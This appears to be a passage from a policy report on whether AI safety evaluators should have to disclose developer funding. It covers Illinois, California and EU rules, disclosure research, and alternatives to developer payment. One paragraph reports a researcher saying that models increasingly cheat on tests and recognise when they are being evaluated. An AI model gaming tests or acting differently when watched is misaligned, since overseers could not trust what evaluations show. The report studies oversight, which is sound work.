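Illinois requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must also state how far outside evaluators took part in the developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk. The audit rules don't seem to require anyone to publish the auditor's fee or other sources of income. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the state has no explicit right to see the full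 report, although the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

California's SB 813 creates an official status for evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed party's control. An organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results.

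An earlier version of the bill required these organisations to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company they assessed, which could have ruled out issuer-pays. The final version drops the word "financial" and expressly permits payment.

The organisations must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on any changes in their funding that bear on their independence. The first report isn't due until at least 12 months after designation, and they can redact it to protect trade secrets or security. This provision doesn't require them to publish a full account of their income or to tell readers of a particular assessment who paid for it. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misrepresents itself in required disclosures or has a conflict that impairs its independence. The conflict provisions described here from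 the evaluators' own standard include no comparable penalty.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with California by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues describe it only as a registration requirement. Registration alone would tell the public who the auditors are, but not who funds them.

Anthropic has supported mandatory evaluation while defining independence narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis quotes the company's proposal that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and that individual reviewers should have no major conflicts. The quoted definition does not cover how much the developer may pay the evaluator. The proposal would also generally let evaluators publish their concerns, except for confidential information.

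The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can use outside evaluations as part of this work. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which would treat independence as a matter of degree. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and gave input on the criteria for financial and management independence.

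Unlike a ban on contingent pay or a yes-or-no checklist, a score could show whether an evaluator gets 5% or 80% of its income from a developer. As proposed, though, the score would mainly help the AI Office decide how much weight to give an evaluation when checking a developer's compliance. A duty to disclose funding publicly would be a separate step. The Commission describes the proposal as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops.

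## Would mandatory disclosure protect users of AI evaluations?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how a funding disclosure affects trust in an AI evaluation. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) warns that readers of industry-funded AI research may not discount conflicted claims enough, but this warning is based on earlier experiments by Cain and colleagues.

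The closest tests concern the disclosure of AI authorship. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which people trusted a text less after learning that AI had written it or helped write it. In one, readers rated the text's quality just as highly but saw its authors as less qualified. That resembles the disclosure penalty, in which clients thought worse of an adviser who had given them good advice. But learning that AI wrote a report is different from learning who paid for it, so any answer for AI evaluators is an inference from how doctors, investors and laboratory volunteers behaved.

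### Which findings carry over?

Social pressure should matter least, because someone who reads a published evaluation can ignore it without offending anyone.

Users of AI evaluations would probably also discount too little for disclosed conflicts. Even trained reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gave much the same scores whether or not they saw authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Large investors were better at discounting analysts' recommendations, but they had seen thousands of them on one simple scale. AI evaluators use different tests, and the models change within months, so readers have little chance to learn an evaluator's usual slant.

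Evaluators also have many ways to slant a result unnoticed. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, an evaluator decides how many approaches to try, which tools to give the model and when to stop. Less effort makes the model look safer, and an outsider can't easily tell how hard the evaluator tried. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. An evaluator that publishes a falsely reassuring result can therefore blame the model's behaviour.

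AI evaluation therefore probably meets two of Cain's conditions for disclosure to backfire, since evaluators have room to slant their results and readers are unlikely to correct for it. It is much less clear whether evaluators would be willing to slant them. An evaluator that has disclosed a fee might feel that readers have been warned. But professionals in Sah's studies typically gave less biased advice when they disclosed, and many AI evaluators describe independence as their purpose and depend on a reputation for it. Different people may also write an organisation's disclosure and run its tests, which should weaken any feeling that disclosure makes slanting acceptable. The laboratory studies tested individuals, so they don't establish how an organisation would react.

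Disclosure might instead persuade evaluators to refuse the money, as most advisers in the dot experiments did when they had the choice. A nonprofit with charitable grants can often afford to do this, but a testing business often can't. Leonard Tang, head of the testing firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that AI needs outside testers "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid the firm for its work on GPT-4o. To refuse such payments, Haize Labs would need other customers willing to buy the same tests.

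Spreading the income across clients is difficult too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Transluce's policy names seven companies as examples of frontier developers. An evaluator that earned all its income from those seven in equal shares would get about 14% from each, or nearly 17% from each of the other six if one left. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could reduce their dependence on developers by also working for other kinds of client.

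A funding statement also leaves out evaluators' dependence on developers for access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues think this dependence could lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions.

### Who could use the information?

Regulators are the users most likely to benefit. They can ask for contracts, question evaluators and compare verdicts across the industry, much as researchers did with Indian credit ratings. But they may not notice a disclosure inside a long technical report. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed people who design, write and use AI evaluations, and heard that policymakers lack time and technical knowledge and often read the reports only at a high level. Evaluators use the reports more. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries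 want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Some regulators can also use government testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, though its American counterpart has far less. Government testers can have conflicts of interest too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received requests to report informally to a White House office. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose money from developers would not reveal such political pressure.

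A business buyer, such as a bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions, is less likely to see the disclosure. It may read only the developer's system card or sales material, which can include a result without the evaluator's funding statement. A mandate would have to cover those summaries as well as the original report. The bank has some alternative to a conflicted evaluation because it can test a released model on its own tasks, but it can't repeat tests on a version without safeguards or check how the developer uses its models internally.

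Some buyers may not want to discount a good result. A company that needs to show its regulator or insurer that it bought a tested model could have as little reason to question the result as Indian banks had to question inflated ratings. The company's customers bear much of the risk. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people use AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. Those people didn't choose the model and will probably never see the evaluation.

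Journalists look for conflicts of interest, and their reporting can force a response. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the United Nations responded after an investigation by Byline Times linked a supposedly independent AI panel to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. A disclosure rule would make such investigations quicker if it covered donors with shares in AI companies as well as the companies themselves.

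Reporters can also compare the terms of an evaluation with what a developer promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers complaints that OpenAI's embedded-assessor programme gave outsiders much less than the "employee level" access its chief executive had offered. But a journalist who finds a conflict can rarely say how much it changed the result.

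Coverage of this kind could lower public trust in every evaluator, including those that refuse developers' money, as seems to have happened to American doctors after Open Payments. Some distrust has nothing to do with developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. People who doubt one evaluation often have no other to consult, because few organisations get the access needed to produce one. The public would benefit from mandatory disclosure mainly if regulators, journalists or large buyers acted on the information.

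Developers use outside evaluations too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add expertise and independence. A developer already knows what it paid, and it can compare the findings with its own tests. But its board may not know the terms its managers agreed to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and directors who rely on an evaluation to challenge the managers who commissioned it have good reason to read the disclosure. A developer would also want to know whether a competitor has invested in its evaluator, as Anthropic did in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI.

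### How much should a disclosure say?

Evaluation reports have usually contained very little information about money. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison for the model. The researchers scored nine features of each report from 0 to 2, and disclosure of these details averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only 8 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies they reviewed required or recommended disclosing this information.

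One proposal is an "audit card", a checklist to accompany each evaluation. It would cover how the developer chose the evaluators, how it paid them, whether it had paid them before and what the contract stopped them from revealing. OpenAI's advice on useful evaluation reports focuses instead on what claim the test examined and what evidence supports the result. Those details are useful for judging the method, but they wouldn't show whether the evaluator had a reason to judge the model leniently.

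Suppose an evaluator has judged a model safe enough to release. Its report could say simply that the work was "partly funded by the developer". Or it could give the following invented details:

- The developer paid a fixed fee of $600,000, out of the evaluator's total cash income of $3 million for the year. It also supplied free use of its models worth $300,000.
- The developer could remove confidential information from the report but could not block publication or change the conclusions. It alone decides whether to renew the contract.
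- Over three years, the evaluator and a second organisation, which takes no money from developers, both assessed the same 40 models. Of the 20 whose developers paid the evaluator, the evaluator approved 16 and the second organisation approved 12 of those 16. Of the other 20, both approved the same 11.

| What a user wants to know | "Partly funded by the developer" | Detailed statement |
|---|---|---|
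| How much income depends on the developer? | More than none | 20% of cash income, or 27% counting free model use |
| Could the developer have hidden a bad result? | Unknown | No |
| Could a bad result cost the evaluator money? | Unknown | It would still receive this year's fee, but might lose the contract |
| How lenient has it been with developers that pay? | Unknown | The second organisation rejected 4 of the 16 models it approved |

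The short version of the disclosure gives only the likely direction of the bias. A reader can't tell from it whether the developer supplied 1% or 90% of the evaluator's income.

The income figures measure the evaluator's temptation to favor the developer. A user gets 27% by adding the value of the free model use to both the developer's contribution and the evaluator's income, which gives $900,000 out of $3.3 million. Both percentages are above the thresholds other professions use. But a large share of income doesn't show that the evaluator gave in to the temptation, so nobody could use it alone to correct the verdict.

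Publication rights affect how strongly a favourable report indicates that a model is safe. Suppose that half of all models are safe enough to release and that any evaluator judges correctly 90% of the time. If a developer hires one evaluator and has to let it publish, a favourable report means a 90% chance that the model is safe enough. If the developer instead hires three evaluators, whose errors are unrelated, and can publish only a favourable report, an unsafe model has about a 27% chance of getting at least one such report, while a safe model is almost certain to get one. A favourable report then means only about a 79% chance that the model is safe enough, even though no evaluator has slanted its report. To calculate this, users need to know both how many evaluators the developer hired and whether the developer could block their reports.

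Past verdicts come closest to measuring bias. In the example, the evaluator approved 80% of the paying developers' models and the second organisation approved 60%, while the two agreed about everyone else's. When the evaluator approves another paying developer's model, a user could reasonably estimate about a one in four chance that the second organisation would disagree. With only 16 approvals, though, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. The second organisation could also be wrong, or could have used a stricter test on those models.

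Real evaluators rarely have records like this, because they often report a score or a list of weaknesses instead of an overall verdict, and seldom assess exactly the same thing. An oversight body could produce the comparison by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to check quality. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors that include how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

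Few ordinary readers would do any of this arithmetic. More detail would mainly help regulators, researchers and journalists, who could turn it into a comparison that other people could use.

The rule would also need to cover developers' own tests, which make up most of the evaluations in system cards. If only outside evaluators had to disclose developer funding, readers might trust them less than a developer that paid for and ran the test itself. This risk is an inference from the mortgage experiment, but requiring the same statement for every evaluation would be an easy precaution.

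### The case for a mandate

Developers and evaluators can currently agree to keep important terms private. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments usually take place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. A mandatory rule would make it harder for a developer to insist on silence, as OpenAI did in its contract with Epoch over FrontierMath. It would also require evaluators to disclose embarrassing ties, which they can leave out under a voluntary rule.

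Disclosure can help even if most readers ignore it. If AI evaluators published data like those required of India's rating agencies, researchers could test whether evaluators that depend more on a developer for income judge its models more favorably. Regulators would then have some evidence for excluding particular evaluators or limiting income from one client.

A mandate may also deter some paid evaluations. An evaluator that could fund itself with grants might refuse a fee if it had to publish the amount alongside its findings, and a developer might decide that a report disclosing a fee wouldn't convince anyone. The dot experiments support this for evaluators that can afford to refuse, but nobody has measured the effect among AI evaluators. The financial evidence is less encouraging, since rating agencies and analysts still showed favouritism despite disclosure.

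The shortage of experts is another argument for disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that so few people have the necessary skills that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, which makes disclosing and managing conflicts especially important. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. Readers would need to know about those ties to judge whether the arrangement was good enough.

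Staufer and colleagues warn that fuller reporting takes time from evaluators who are already stretched, especially small ones, and that outsiders may struggle to check what evaluators disclose. Most of the financial details should be easy to report, because an organisation already knows its income and has its contract. Checking them is harder and would require a regulator with access to the accounts and contracts.

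### Why disclosure shouldn't replace other rules

All three proposals call for more than disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, along with limits on income from any single client, separation between audits and consulting, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they stand to gain from a larger market for audits. Their stricter measures would restrict that market, which makes those measures more credible.

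A disclosure rule is cheaper and less disruptive than any of these, so lawmakers could be tempted to adopt only that. But the evidence on discounting contradicts the argument that most users can make up their own minds once they know who paid. American accounting firms made that argument before Enron, and an AI developer could make it too.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Adding a funding statement to a narrow audit would tell readers about the auditor's conflict of interest, but risks outside the audit's scope would still go unexamined.

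Requiring evaluators to disclose their funding also wouldn't stop developers from avoiding evaluations or withholding the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that developers who can choose when to be reviewed may commission reviews when they expect good news. Some contracts could let the developer block the findings and announce only that a review occurred, which readers might mistake for a clean result. The paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information from these reports but couldn't remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

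Developers and evaluators might also rearrange payments to avoid a narrow rule, as Indian insurance agents did by switching products. A rule limited to fees would miss free model use, donations from employees and a promise of future consulting work. A broader rule would cover more of these but rely more on evaluators to judge which relationships matter. American auditors already have to make this judgement. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, they must describe in writing any relationship that could reasonably bear on their independence and discuss its possible effects with the client.

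Changing who pays would remove more of the conflict. Brundage and colleagues list several possibilities, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-risk work. Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they would need to sell enough AI insurance to make the audits worth paying for. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these options, since few studies have tested them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is encouraging, but it changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so it doesn't show that a different payer would be enough.

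Brundage and colleagues called in January 2026 for progress on alternative payment models by the end of that year. Illinois and California have since passed laws that still let developers pay for their own assessments. Requiring evaluators to publish their income and contracts would at least show lawmakers how much income a common fund would have to replace, and which evaluators could not operate without developers' fees.
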